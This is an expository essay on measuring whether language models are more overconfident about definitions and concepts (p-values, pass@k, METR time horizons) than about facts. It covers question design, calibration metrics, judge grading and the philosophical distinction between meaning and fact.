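Quantities such as the p-value have exact definitions, so someone who has the definition slightly wrong will usually get a different number. This makes numerical answers easier to mark than free-text definitions. The common mistakes are also well documented. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on how language models communicate risk, notes that even skilled professionals such as doctors often misinterpret statistical uncertainty.

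Researchers can write multiple-choice questions in which each wrong option is the number that one of these mistakes would produce. A model's wrong answer then shows which mistake it probably made.

### The p-value

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Many people take this to mean that a significant result has only a 5% chance of being false.

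Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. The tests detect 80% of real effects (their power), so 80 true hypotheses give significant results. By chance, so do 5% of the 900 false hypotheses, which is 45. Of the 125 significant results, 45 are therefore false, or 36%. In general, if a share π of the hypotheses are true, α is the threshold and w is the power,

share of significant results that are false = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + wπ]

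The mistake is to confuse a share of the false hypotheses (5%) with a share of the significant results (36%). The same example also provides the answers to two more questions.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---:|
| What share of the significant results are false? | 45/125 = 36% |
| What share of the false hypotheses give significant results? | 45/900 = 5% |
| What share of all the tests give false positives? | 45/1,000 = 4.5% |
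| What share of the true hypotheses do the tests miss? | 20/100 = 20% |

A researcher can ask all four questions with the same four options. Each option is then the right answer to one question, so a model can't do well just by avoiding the famous wrong answer.

The question's figures should put the right answer well away from 5%. If half the hypotheses were true, 25 of 425 significant results would be false, or 5.9%, which is so close to 5% that a model with the wrong definition might pass. The question must also include the words "below 0.05", because the 36% is an average that includes very strong results. If the tests are two-sided z-tests and the real effects are all equally large, a result with a p-value of almost exactly 0.05 is only about 2.4 times as likely for a true hypothesis as for a false one. False hypotheses outnumber true ones nine to one, so about 79% of such results are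 false.

Confidence intervals can be tested the same way. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. On average, about 83% of repeat studies of equal size would give an estimate inside the first study's interval, not 95% as some people think, because both estimates vary. The standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either estimate, and 83% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96/√2 ≈ 1.39 standard deviations of the mean.

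A researcher can measure calibration by asking the model for a probability for every option. Suppose one model puts 80% on "5%" and 10% on "36%", while another puts 45% on "5%" and 40% on "36%". Both would wrongly choose "5%", but only the first model is confident in this common mistake.

### Five attempts at 70%

Success rates over several attempts can also cause confusion. Suppose a model makes five independent attempts at a task, with a 70% chance of solving it each time. Four different numbers could describe its success.

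| What has to happen | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---:|
| One particular attempt succeeds | 0.7 | 70% |
| At least one attempt succeeds | 1 − 0.3⁵ | 99.8% |
| At least three succeed | 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ | 83.7% |
| All five succeed | 0.7⁵ | 16.8% |

AI researchers call the second quantity pass@5, and some call the last one pass^5. The names are easy to mix up, but the values differ by 83 percentage points. A good question describes a situation without naming the measure. If a program can check five attempts and keep one that works, the relevant figure is 99.8%. If five customers each need a correct answer from a single attempt, the chance that all five get one is 16.8%.

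These calculations fail if some tasks are much easier for the model than others. METR, a research non-profit that measures AI capabilities, gives an example on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

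If the agent succeeds half the time on each of the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50%. Someone who applied that rate to every task would calculate a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 3% chance of five successes. The correct figures are 66% and 34%, because further attempts never produce a success on tasks the agent always fails or a failure on tasks it always solves. Anyone writing a question about repeated attempts should therefore state whether the success rate is for one task or an average over many.

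### What METR's hours measure

METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which it predicts the model will succeed half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a human expert. METR times people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the model's success from the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

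Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put this formally. If p(t) is the probability that a model solves a task with human time t, its horizon at success rate q is the time t for which p(t) = q. METR's original curve has the form

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a − b log₂ t

where a and b are fitted to the model's results. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b).

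Suppose an AI system has a horizon of four hours, and its odds of success double whenever the time a human needs halves. It succeeds on 50% of four-hour tasks, 67% of two-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. A researcher could give a language model these details and ask how many of 100 one-hour tasks the system will probably fail. The answer is 20, but someone who thinks a four-hour horizon means the system can do every task shorter than four hours would answer none.

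METR's page corrects several misreadings, which could supply further questions.

| Misreading of a four-hour horizon | Correction |
|---|---|
| The model can work alone for four hours | The hours are human time, and AI agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete |
| It can do any intellectual task that takes a person four hours | The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity |
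| It can do four hours of an experienced employee's work | The comparison is closer to a new hire or contractor who lacks the background |
| Solving 1,000 one-hour problems would show a 1,000-hour horizon | That is a one-hour task done 1,000 times |

In a note published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors writes that a four-hour horizon doesn't mean people can hand a model every task shorter than that, because some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. In the example above, the curve would reach 99% at about two and a half minutes, though according to the note, METR's tasks can't measure horizons at such high reliability. Horizons also vary with the kind of task, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software.

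The human time also needs an operational definition, a statement of exactly what to measure or compute. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one engineer finishes in an hour and another in four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5 hours. The METR note estimates that ordinary averages would be about 25% higher overall. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the 228 tasks have no usable human times, so METR uses an expert's figure instead.

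Another choice is whether to count failed attempts when measuring how long tasks take humans. METR leaves them out, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A question that asks a model to compute a horizon must therefore specify these conventions, but a question about the trend can leave them out.

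Some questions about the horizon are not yet settled. On METR's original curve, a rise from 3 to 30 minutes counts the same as one from 30 minutes to five hours, because both are tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that the first rise is much easier, because tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. An answer key could include this finding only if it attributed it to their analysis.

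The key also needs a date. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

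Newsroom America's summary describes the horizon as the length of tasks that models "could successfully complete", leaving out the 50% success rate that is part of the definition. It also gives a doubling time of four months for the original plot, whereas the METR note gives six to seven months for the long-run trend.

### Learning a mistake from text

If many articles leave out the 50%, a model trained on them may leave it out too. This is the usual explanation for why models would be confident in common human mistakes.

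Suppose 70% of the passages in a model's training text that explain a significant result explain it wrongly. A base model's training penalty is lowest when its probabilities match the text, so the model would learn to give the wrong explanation about 70% of the time. Its confidence in that explanation, measured by sampling, would then be about 70%, even though the answer key would mark it wrong.

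A model can also learn that textbooks and press releases explain p-values differently, and answer a careful question as a textbook would. Statisticians have published many corrections of the p-value mistake, so the right explanation is common too. METR introduced the time horizon only in 2025, so models have fewer corrections to learn from and may make more mistakes about it than about p-values, although nobody seems to have tested this.

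Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built TruthfulQA in 2021 to test whether models repeat human misconceptions. It has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful on these questions but did better on ordinary trivia questions with a similar structure. This pattern is consistent with larger models imitating their training text more closely, including its mistakes.

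Further training has since removed many of these mistakes. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA before training with human feedback, but much better afterwards. But Tian and colleagues found that GPT-4's confidence was still far less well calibrated on TruthfulQA than on ordinary trivia.

Training a model on more text about a subject may not correct its mistakes. In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) tried several ways of turning a small model into a statistics specialist. The versions that started from a base model never developed meaningful statistical reasoning, even after extensive further training, while those that started from a model already trained to follow instructions did much better. The model has only 3 billion parameters, so these results are a poor guide to what the largest models can learn.

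In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could pick the right option in TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version almost 80% of the time without looking at the question. A test can prevent this by using the same options for several questions, as in the p-value example. TruthfulQA also consists mostly of questions of fact, so it supports the explanation but doesn't show how often models learn wrong definitions.

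### Results from statistics and physics tests

Concept inventories are tests whose wrong options are common mistakes. The best known is the Force Concept Inventory, a physics test from 1992. In a 2025 study, Gerd Kortemeyer and colleagues gave GPT-4o a wide range of physics inventories as images, in many languages. Except in laboratory skills, it did better than the average undergraduate who had taken a course in the subject. It did worse on questions that required it to interpret a picture than on those with text alone.

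The Comprehensive Assessment of Outcomes in Statistics (CAOS) is a similar test for a first university course in statistics. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave it to 15 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, along with a school exam, a doctoral exam and some questions from the Advanced Placement exam. They asked each of the 90 questions separately and collected an answer and an explanation. So far they have marked the 73 multiple-choice questions, 40 of which come from CAOS.

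Scores ranged from 54.8% to 78.1%, and newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company. Gemini 3.1 had the best score on CAOS alone, at 82.5%. The table breaks down the answers that four of the models gave to all 73 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No conclusion | No response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.3 | 78.1% | 21.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 76.7% | 17.8% | 5.5% | 0% |
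| GPT-5 | 67.1% | 9.6% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 54.8% | 20.5% | 4.1% | 20.5% |

These scores understate the models' knowledge of statistics. Twenty-four of the questions depend on an image, and seven questions in the school exam need a result from an earlier question that the models weren't given. McGee and colleagues counted "no conclusion" as wrong even when a model correctly answered that it lacked information.

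Grok 4.3 scores higher by this measure, but a definite answer from GPT-5 was more likely to be right. GPT-5 gave a definite answer to 56 of the 73 questions and got 49 right (87.5%). Grok answered all 73, including some that lacked the necessary information, and got 57 right (78.1%). These results don't show which model is better calibrated, because the two answered different sets of questions and neither stated how confident it was.

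McGee and colleagues also checked every question that at most one model had answered correctly and found two errors in the school exam's official answers. One confused stratified sampling, which draws separately from each group in a population, with simple random sampling. Left uncorrected, such an error would make a model that was confident and right look overconfident. Agreement among models can help find these errors, but a person has to make the final decision because the models may all have learned the same mistake.

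McGee and colleagues conclude that models differ much more in how reliably they apply statistical concepts than in which concepts they invoke. They base this on a program that sorted the words of the models' explanations into 20 topics, such as hypothesis testing and the interpretation of confidence intervals, and found a similar mix for every model. But the models were answering the same questions, so they would have used much of the same vocabulary anyway. The mix was also similar for right and wrong answers, which suggests that the method doesn't distinguish correct uses of "confidence interval" from incorrect ones. The scores do show that models differ in reliability, but some of that difference comes from reading images and declining to answer.

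Older models did worse on harder statistical questions. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2025) gave 46 statistical puzzles and paradoxes to three 2024 models, GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2. The models got 52% to 61% right, where guessing would give 39%. When asked to think again, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral often changed their answers and became less accurate. On a separate set of 250 questions about logical fallacies, both GPT models gave every answer a confidence of 100, although no model got more than about 70% right. This is severe overconfidence about logic, but the questions didn't test the models' confidence about definitions.

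The strongest current models should get the textbook versions of the p-value and repeated-attempt examples right, since each needs only a well-known definition and a few lines of arithmetic. Whether they would get the time horizon right is less certain, because it is newer and people misreport it more often. No published study seems to have tested the newest models on these three definitions and recorded their confidence.

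Errors are more likely when a model has to decide what to measure. Multiple-choice questions about existing quantities don't test this decision, because the question's author has already chosen the quantity. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Designing an evaluation takes much more than knowing definitions, so the failures may have other causes.

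## Comparing concept questions with matched fact questions

To find out whether a model is less calibrated about concepts than about facts, researchers need two sets of questions that are alike in every other way that affects calibration. Nobody seems to have made this comparison. Researchers would have to match the sets on subject, answer format, accuracy and how often the terms or names occur in text, then ask the same model for its confidence on both sets by the same method.

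Comparisons without matching are hard to interpret. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on English trivia and on 201 questions in Marathi about local events. The calibration error of its stated confidence was 0.077 on the trivia and 0.255 on the local questions. Translating the trivia into Marathi raised the error by only 0.045, so the language explains little of the gap. But the two sets differed in other ways, including how Kale graded them, and he says the gap can't be attributed to local knowledge alone without a matched test.

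### What to match

The two questions about the metre already share a subject, and four options for each would give them the same format. The year of the first speed-of-light definition could have the options 1889, 1960, 1983 and 2018. The current definition could have these:

- the length of a platinum-iridium bar
- a fixed number of wavelengths of krypton light
- the distance light travels in a vacuum in a fixed time
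- the distance light travels in air in that time

Most of the wrong options come from the metre's history.

The question format matters because including wrong answers as options can change a model's calibration. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (2025) reports that adding these options made larger models much better calibrated, while smaller models still struggled. A study that compared multiple-choice facts with free-text definitions would therefore partly measure the effect of the format.

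The request for confidence also has to be the same for concept and fact questions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) found that models gave their own answers up to 26% more confidence than identical answers from a user. So a study shouldn't compare a model's confidence in its own answers about facts with its confidence in someone else's definitions. The timing of the request can matter even more. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o estimated how many of ten questions it could answer, separately from answering them. On expert-level physics, this cut its calibration error from 0.434 to 0.211.

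Models also recall more about things that appear often in their training text. In *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), a model's size and a topic's frequency together accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well 16 models recalled scholarly references. Researchers can estimate frequency by counting the documents in a large collection that contain each term or name. The count is only a rough guide, since far more documents mention the metre than define it or give the year of its redefinition.

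### Why accuracy matters

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) discusses a 1977 study in which people chose between two answers to general knowledge questions. They were overconfident on sets where they got less than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets.

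Models show the same pattern. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, and found an average confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. One set, LifeEval, varies the difficulty while keeping the task the same. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which they will die, and estimates the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years. US actuarial tables supply the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' confidence averaged 34.2%, compared with a true probability of 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, their confidence averaged 80.5%, compared with a true probability of 92.0%.

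The next table shows how two of the models did on science questions (SciQ) and on logic puzzles from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

| Model | Questions | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | Science | 92% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | Logic | 86% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Science | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Logic | 97% | 97% |

GPT-4o was overconfident on the logic puzzles, but Gemini was well calibrated on the same puzzles, which were easy for it. GPT-4o's overconfidence therefore probably had more to do with difficulty than with logic as a subject. Difficulty could also explain overconfidence about definitions.

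The only reliable way to match questions by difficulty is to measure the model's accuracy on them, because researchers can't tell how hard a question is for a model just by reading it. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o college-level questions in several sciences. It got 95.7% right in biology, with a calibration error of 0.04, but only 59% right in chemistry, with a calibration error of 0.31. Models' own difficulty ratings aren't much help either. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), models rated the difficulty of problems from a graduate economics exam, and the correlation between these ratings and their accuracy was only −0.185.

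### Matching without creating a false difference

Measured accuracy depends partly on luck, and luck alone can produce a hard-easy effect. Juslin and colleagues give an example with four sets of questions. On each set, someone's average confidence and true accuracy are both 75%, but by chance they score 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%. They seem underconfident on the sets with high scores and overconfident on the others, although they are perfectly calibrated.

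Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, shows that this happens almost everywhere. Let d be the accuracy on a test and f the average confidence, so that overconfidence is f − d. Across several tests,

cov(d, f − d) = cov(d, f) − var(d)

A negative result means overconfidence is greater on tests with lower scores. The result is always negative if accuracy varies more than confidence from test to test, as it usually does. Even a judge who is perfectly calibrated on every question will nearly always get a negative result. LifeEval avoids this problem because it compares confidence with a true probability instead of a score that depends on luck. Its results show that the models adjusted their confidence too little.

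Careless matching can create a false difference too. If a researcher lowers the accuracy on facts by discarding questions that the model got right, even a calibrated model will look overconfident about facts, as with SimpleQA's selection of questions. This could hide real overconfidence about concepts.

A better method is to use harder kinds of fact question, such as asking for the month of an event instead of the year. The researcher can measure accuracy on a trial batch, adjust the mix of questions, and then run the real test with new questions of the same kinds.

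Matching questions on both accuracy and frequency may be impossible. If definitions are harder than facts about equally common things, researchers could report two comparisons. Matching on frequency alone would show how much more overconfident a model is about concepts in practice, whatever the reason. Matching on accuracy as well would show whether difficulty explains the difference.

Two sets of questions with equal accuracy can still differ in how tricky they are. Juslin and colleagues reviewed studies of people and found that hand-picked and representative questions gave different results even after allowing for difficulty. Boundary cases are hand-picked to catch mistakes, so the matching fact questions should have equally tempting wrong answers, such as the other dates in the metre's history.

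### Eight hundred answers

Suppose a researcher has matched two sets of 400 questions and gets these (invented) results from one model.

| Questions | Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Facts | 90% | 200 | 176 | 88% | 2 |
| Facts | 60% | 200 | 116 | 58% | 2 |
| Concepts | 90% | 300 | 225 | 75% | 15 |
| Concepts | 60% | 100 | 55 | 55% | 5 |

The model is about equally accurate on the two sets, with 73% of the facts right and 70% of the concepts. But the expected calibration errors are very different:

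Facts: (200/400) × 0.02 + (200/400) × 0.02 = 0.02

Concepts: (300/400) × 0.15 + (100/400) × 0.05 = 0.125

If the researcher scored all 800 answers together, the error would be about 0.07. That is too high for the facts and much too low for the concepts. Manggala and colleagues propose a stricter definition of calibration to deal with this problem, which requires confidence to match accuracy within every group of questions:

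P(right | confidence = p, group = g) = p for every p and g

Correcting a model's confidences without regard to groups may not achieve this. Manggala and colleagues measured an average error within groups of 0.639 for the model Mistral on the MMLU exam. A standard correction that ignored the groups reduced the error to 0.352, and one that took them into account reduced it to 0.149. A program grouped questions and answers with similar text, so the groups don't correspond to facts and concepts.

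In the example, the model is overconfident by 2 points on facts and 12.5 on concepts, a difference of 10.5 points. Its lower accuracy on concepts accounts for 3 of those points, and its higher average confidence (82.5% against 75%) accounts for the other 7.5. Difficulty alone can't easily explain the higher confidence, because a model should be less confident on harder questions. If its confidence didn't change with difficulty, it would be only 3 points more overconfident on concepts. Claude Haiku 3's confidence was almost this unresponsive to difficulty on LifeEval, where its overconfidence rose by about one point for each point of difficulty. For the reasoning models, the average rise was 0.17 points.

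Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Among the answers at 90% confidence, accuracy is 13 points lower on concepts, and the standard error of this difference is

√(0.88 × 0.12/200 + 0.75 × 0.25/300) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 20 points. At 60% confidence, the difference is 3 points with a standard error of 6, so those answers show very little.

The calibration error of 0.02 on the facts isn't evidence of miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated model would average about 0.02 on either set, because chance moves each group's accuracy away from its confidence and the formula counts every gap as positive. This error is larger in small samples. A perfectly calibrated model with confidences spread evenly between 50% and 95% would score about 0.10 with ten groups of ten answers and 0.03 with ten groups of 100. A small set of concept questions would therefore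 look worse than a large set of fact questions even if the model were equally calibrated on both.

### Grading the definitions

A program can check a year by matching text, but grading a free-text definition takes judgement. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared the verdicts of automatic graders with those of people on 450 answers. Most graders based on word overlap did poorly, and one widely used score favoured short answers, which would count against longer ones such as definitions. Language models used as graders agreed most closely with people.

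Such judges may still share the misconceptions they are supposed to catch. In the example, the model gave 75 wrong answers about concepts at 90% confidence. If the judge marked 30 of those answers correct, measured accuracy would rise from 75% to 85%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy would shrink from 15 points to 5. The risk is probably greatest when the same model writes and grades the definitions.

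Random errors by the judge also bias calibration measurements, although Santilli and colleagues show that they only add noise to comparisons of how well different methods separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model is right on 90% of both dates and definitions, always with 90% confidence, and the judge misgrades 2% of the dates and 10% of the definitions at random. Because most answers are right, most of the judge's errors mark right answers as wrong. Measured accuracy is 88.4% for dates and 82% for definitions, so the model looks about 6 points more overconfident about definitions even though it is equally calibrated on both.

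Experts should therefore grade a random sample from each set without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's confidence. Researchers should report how often the experts and the judge agree, but a judge can agree with experts often and still misstate the model's accuracy. Suppose experts accept 45 of 60 definitions, and the judge accepts the same 45 and six more. They agree on 90% of the definitions, and Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, is 0.69. Researchers usually call this "substantial" agreement, yet the judge puts accuracy at 85% when the experts put it at 75%.

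Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, shows that a judge with substantial agreement can produce a finding that looks significant but is false. He recommends using the experts' sample to correct the judge's scores, a method called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

corrected accuracy = judge's score on all answers + (experts' score − judge's score on the sample)

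If the judge accepted 85% of all the definitions, the corrected figure would be 85% + (75% − 85%) = 75%. With 60 expert grades, the correction has a standard error of about 4 points, too large to detect small differences. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human grades, but a study like this would need hundreds. For terms the experts disagree on, researchers would have to survey how people use them instead.

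### Several questions about one concept

Several questions about one concept provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for standard errors that accounts for this. For DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the corrected standard error was three times the usual one.

If every concept has m questions, the formula multiplies the usual standard error by approximately

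√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the model's results on two questions about the same concept. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if the model gets either all the questions about a concept right or all of them wrong. Suppose the 300 concept answers at 90% confidence came from 100 concepts with three questions each. In the worst case, with ρ = 1, the standard error of the 13-point difference would rise from 3.4 to 4.9 points, and the difference would still be unlikely to be due to chance.

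Detecting a smaller difference in overconfidence takes many more concepts. The table shows how many questions each set needs for an 80% chance of detecting a given difference at the usual 5% significance level. The numbers come from Miller's sample-size formula, adapted to two separate sets of questions, and assume the same amount of variation as in the 800-answer example. The last column also assumes that ρ is 0.5 in both sets, with the fact questions grouped by person or event.

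| True difference | One question per concept | Four questions per concept |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 points | 300 questions | 750 questions on about 190 concepts |
| 5 points | 1,200 questions | 3,000 questions on about 750 concepts |

Writing four questions per concept reduces the number of concepts needed but increases the total number of questions. That may be worthwhile if finding terms with a settled definition is harder than writing questions about them.

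Asking the same question repeatedly helps less, because it averages out the randomness in a model's answers but adds no new concepts. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Asking each question four times instead of once then halves the variance of the average score, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds.

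### Signs that a reported difference is an artefact

- The model is much less accurate on the concept questions, or the researchers made accuracy equal by discarding questions after seeing its answers.
- The difference disappears in models that find the concept questions as easy as the facts.
- The concept questions are mostly boundary cases, while the fact questions have no tempting wrong answers.
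- The concept set is much smaller, and the only evidence is a higher expected calibration error.
- The model declined many more questions in one set, and the researchers scored only the ones it answered.
- Experts checked the judge's grades for facts but not for definitions.
- A handful of misunderstood terms account for most of the confident errors.

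## Whether conceptual miscalibration is a separate failing

A model's overconfidence about definitions may have the same cause as its overconfidence about dates, or something about concepts may produce a different kind of error. If there is only one failing, researchers can estimate a model's calibration about definitions from fact questions of equal difficulty, and training that fixes overconfidence in one area should fix it in the other. If there are two, a model could do well on every test of factual calibration and still be confidently wrong about what its terms mean.

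### The case for a single failing

On one view, a definition is a fact about how people use a word. For example, doctors use "arthritis" for inflammation of the joints. A language model learns this the same way it learns the date of a battle, from text in which people state it or take it for granted.

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a deeper reason for doubting the distinction in his 1951 essay "Two Dogmas of Empiricism". Many philosophers had divided true statements into those true because of what their words mean, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", and those true because of how the world is. Quine pointed out that "Brutus killed Caesar" depends on both. It would be false if Brutus had stayed at home, but also if "killed" meant "fathered". Quine argued that nobody had managed to say which statements, if any, depend on meaning alone without circular reasoning, in which truth by meaning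 is explained by sameness of meaning and sameness of meaning by truth by meaning. He also thought people could give up any statement, even a definition, if enough of their other beliefs changed.

A statement can change from a definition to a factual claim. From 1889 to 1960, the platinum-iridium prototype was one metre long by definition, but since the metre was redefined in 1960, the prototype's length has had to be measured.

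Paul Grice and Peter Strawson replied to Quine in 1956 that people agree about how to classify new examples, so there must be some distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact. In their example, we wouldn't believe a neighbour who said that his three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, but we wouldn't know what he meant if he said that the child was an adult. Even if Quine was right, researchers can separate questions about one event from questions about what a term covers. His argument would only remove one reason to expect models to treat the two kinds of question differently.

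Conceptual miscalibration may not be a separate failing. Concept questions may simply be harder, because many technical terms are rare, and Michael and colleagues found that models adjust their confidence too little for difficulty.

A gap in calibration between two sets of questions can disappear when the sets have a similar number of options and models are compared at similar accuracy. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested small models on two sets of factual statements. Calibration was much worse on FACTOR, which has four options per question, than on BEAR, which has up to 60. When they cut BEAR's questions to five options, models with similar accuracy had almost equal calibration errors on the two sets. For example, GPT-2 Large got 49.0% right on BEAR with an error of 0.33, and OPT-6.7B got 49.3% right on FACTOR with an error of 0.32.

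Matching models on accuracy doesn't remove every gap, though. Kissling and colleagues also paired models that predict the next word with equally accurate models that fill in blanks, and the second group still had clearly worse Brier scores (0.29 against 0.19 for one pair with about 16% accuracy). A matched comparison could therefore also show a difference in calibration between concepts and facts, if there is one.

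### The case for two

One mistake about a concept can cause many wrong answers, because a model applies the same concept to many cases. A model that takes "calibrated" to mean "accurate" will misjudge every forecaster who is one but not the other. Having the wrong year for the metre's redefinition causes few other errors.

The mistake will also recur when researchers repeat the question, so confidence estimated from repeated samples won't reveal it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, present a method for detecting errors that do vary between samples. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. The researchers distinguish such errors from those a model makes consistently because it learned from mistaken text.

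However, models also make consistent errors about facts. Many popular misconceptions are factual, and one wrong fact can lead to others. Someone who has the wrong birth year for Lincoln will get his age wrong at every event in his life. Errors about concepts also don't always come from misapplying a stable rule. In the potemkin study, GPT-4o contradicted itself about its own examples. The case for two separate failings therefore depends on the claim that errors about concepts are consistent more often than errors about equally difficult facts.

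### Familiar words with unfamiliar definitions

*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) comes close to testing this. It looks at words that a document defines in its own way. One contract, for example, uses "Trademarks" to mean only the names on an attached list, and another clause requires the distributor to report unauthorised use of the Trademarks. A model that sees only this clause will probably say that the distributor must report the use of a confusingly similar name, even if the name isn't on the list.

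Their most controlled test used invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, which included common words with new meanings, made-up words, and words with their usual meanings. The table shows how often two models chose the wrong option out of four without having seen the definitions.

| Kind of term | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2% | 36.5% |
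| Invented word | 25.3% | 12.7% |
| Word with its usual meaning | 14.8% | 4.2% |

Rarity alone can't explain this order, because the invented words are the rarest. The models seem to have done worst where they already had a meaning they could use instead.

Many of the errors were consistent. DeepSeek got 229 of 761 questions wrong at first, and on 93 of those (41%) it gave the same wrong answer in all ten further samples. After a majority vote of the ten, 65% of the errors on redefined words remained, compared with 43% of the errors on words with their usual meanings.

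The model's confidence was a poor guide to which of its answers about redefined words were wrong. Wu and Xiao measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer looked more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For redefined words, the figure was 56% when they judged doubt by disagreement among the ten samples and 46% when they used stated confidence. For the other two kinds of word, the figures ranged from 60% to 72%. These figures measure discrimination, so they don't show how far the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy.

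The models could mostly use the definitions when given them. The original definitions raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 70% to 97%. When the model instead wrote its own explanation of each term from memory, accuracy rose only to 71%, because the explanations corrected 86 wrong answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. Asking a model to define its terms first therefore does little to prevent errors when its definition is wrong.

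These results fit both positions. The errors are consistent and hard to detect, as we would expect if conceptual miscalibration were a separate failing. The definitions are also conceptual even by Quine's standards, since he accepted that people can give an expression a meaning by announcing it. But a contract's definition of "Trademarks" is also an arbitrary fact about one document, and a model that hasn't seen it can't work it out. The study has no matched questions about facts, so it doesn't show whether a model would be just as consistently wrong about, for example, a company that shares its name with a more famous one.

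Models also drafted most of the answer keys. When two other models checked 20 of the questions about invented vocabularies, both supported the key on 18. Both supported it on only 13 of 20 questions about contracts, so the results on contracts are less reliable.

### What people overestimate

Psychologists have found that people overestimate some kinds of knowledge more than others. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people how well they understood how things such as zippers and can openers work. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024), participants rated their understanding of 48 items on a seven-point scale, then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings were lower when they rated themselves again.

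Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), procedures (such as cooking pasta) or the plots of films. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Knowing more doesn't necessarily prevent it. Gaviria and Corredor cite later work in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own degree, but not everyday topics.

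Even a great scientist can give a wrong explanation for a correct answer. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) recount that Isaac Newton, in the 1690s, correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable, but the reason he then gave in words would have produced wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

Defining something, however, is different from explaining how it works. "Molecules with two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom" is an adequate definition of water, but as Shiffrin and colleagues note, it doesn't explain what makes water freeze or boil. Someone could be well calibrated about the definition but badly overconfident about how freezing and boiling work.

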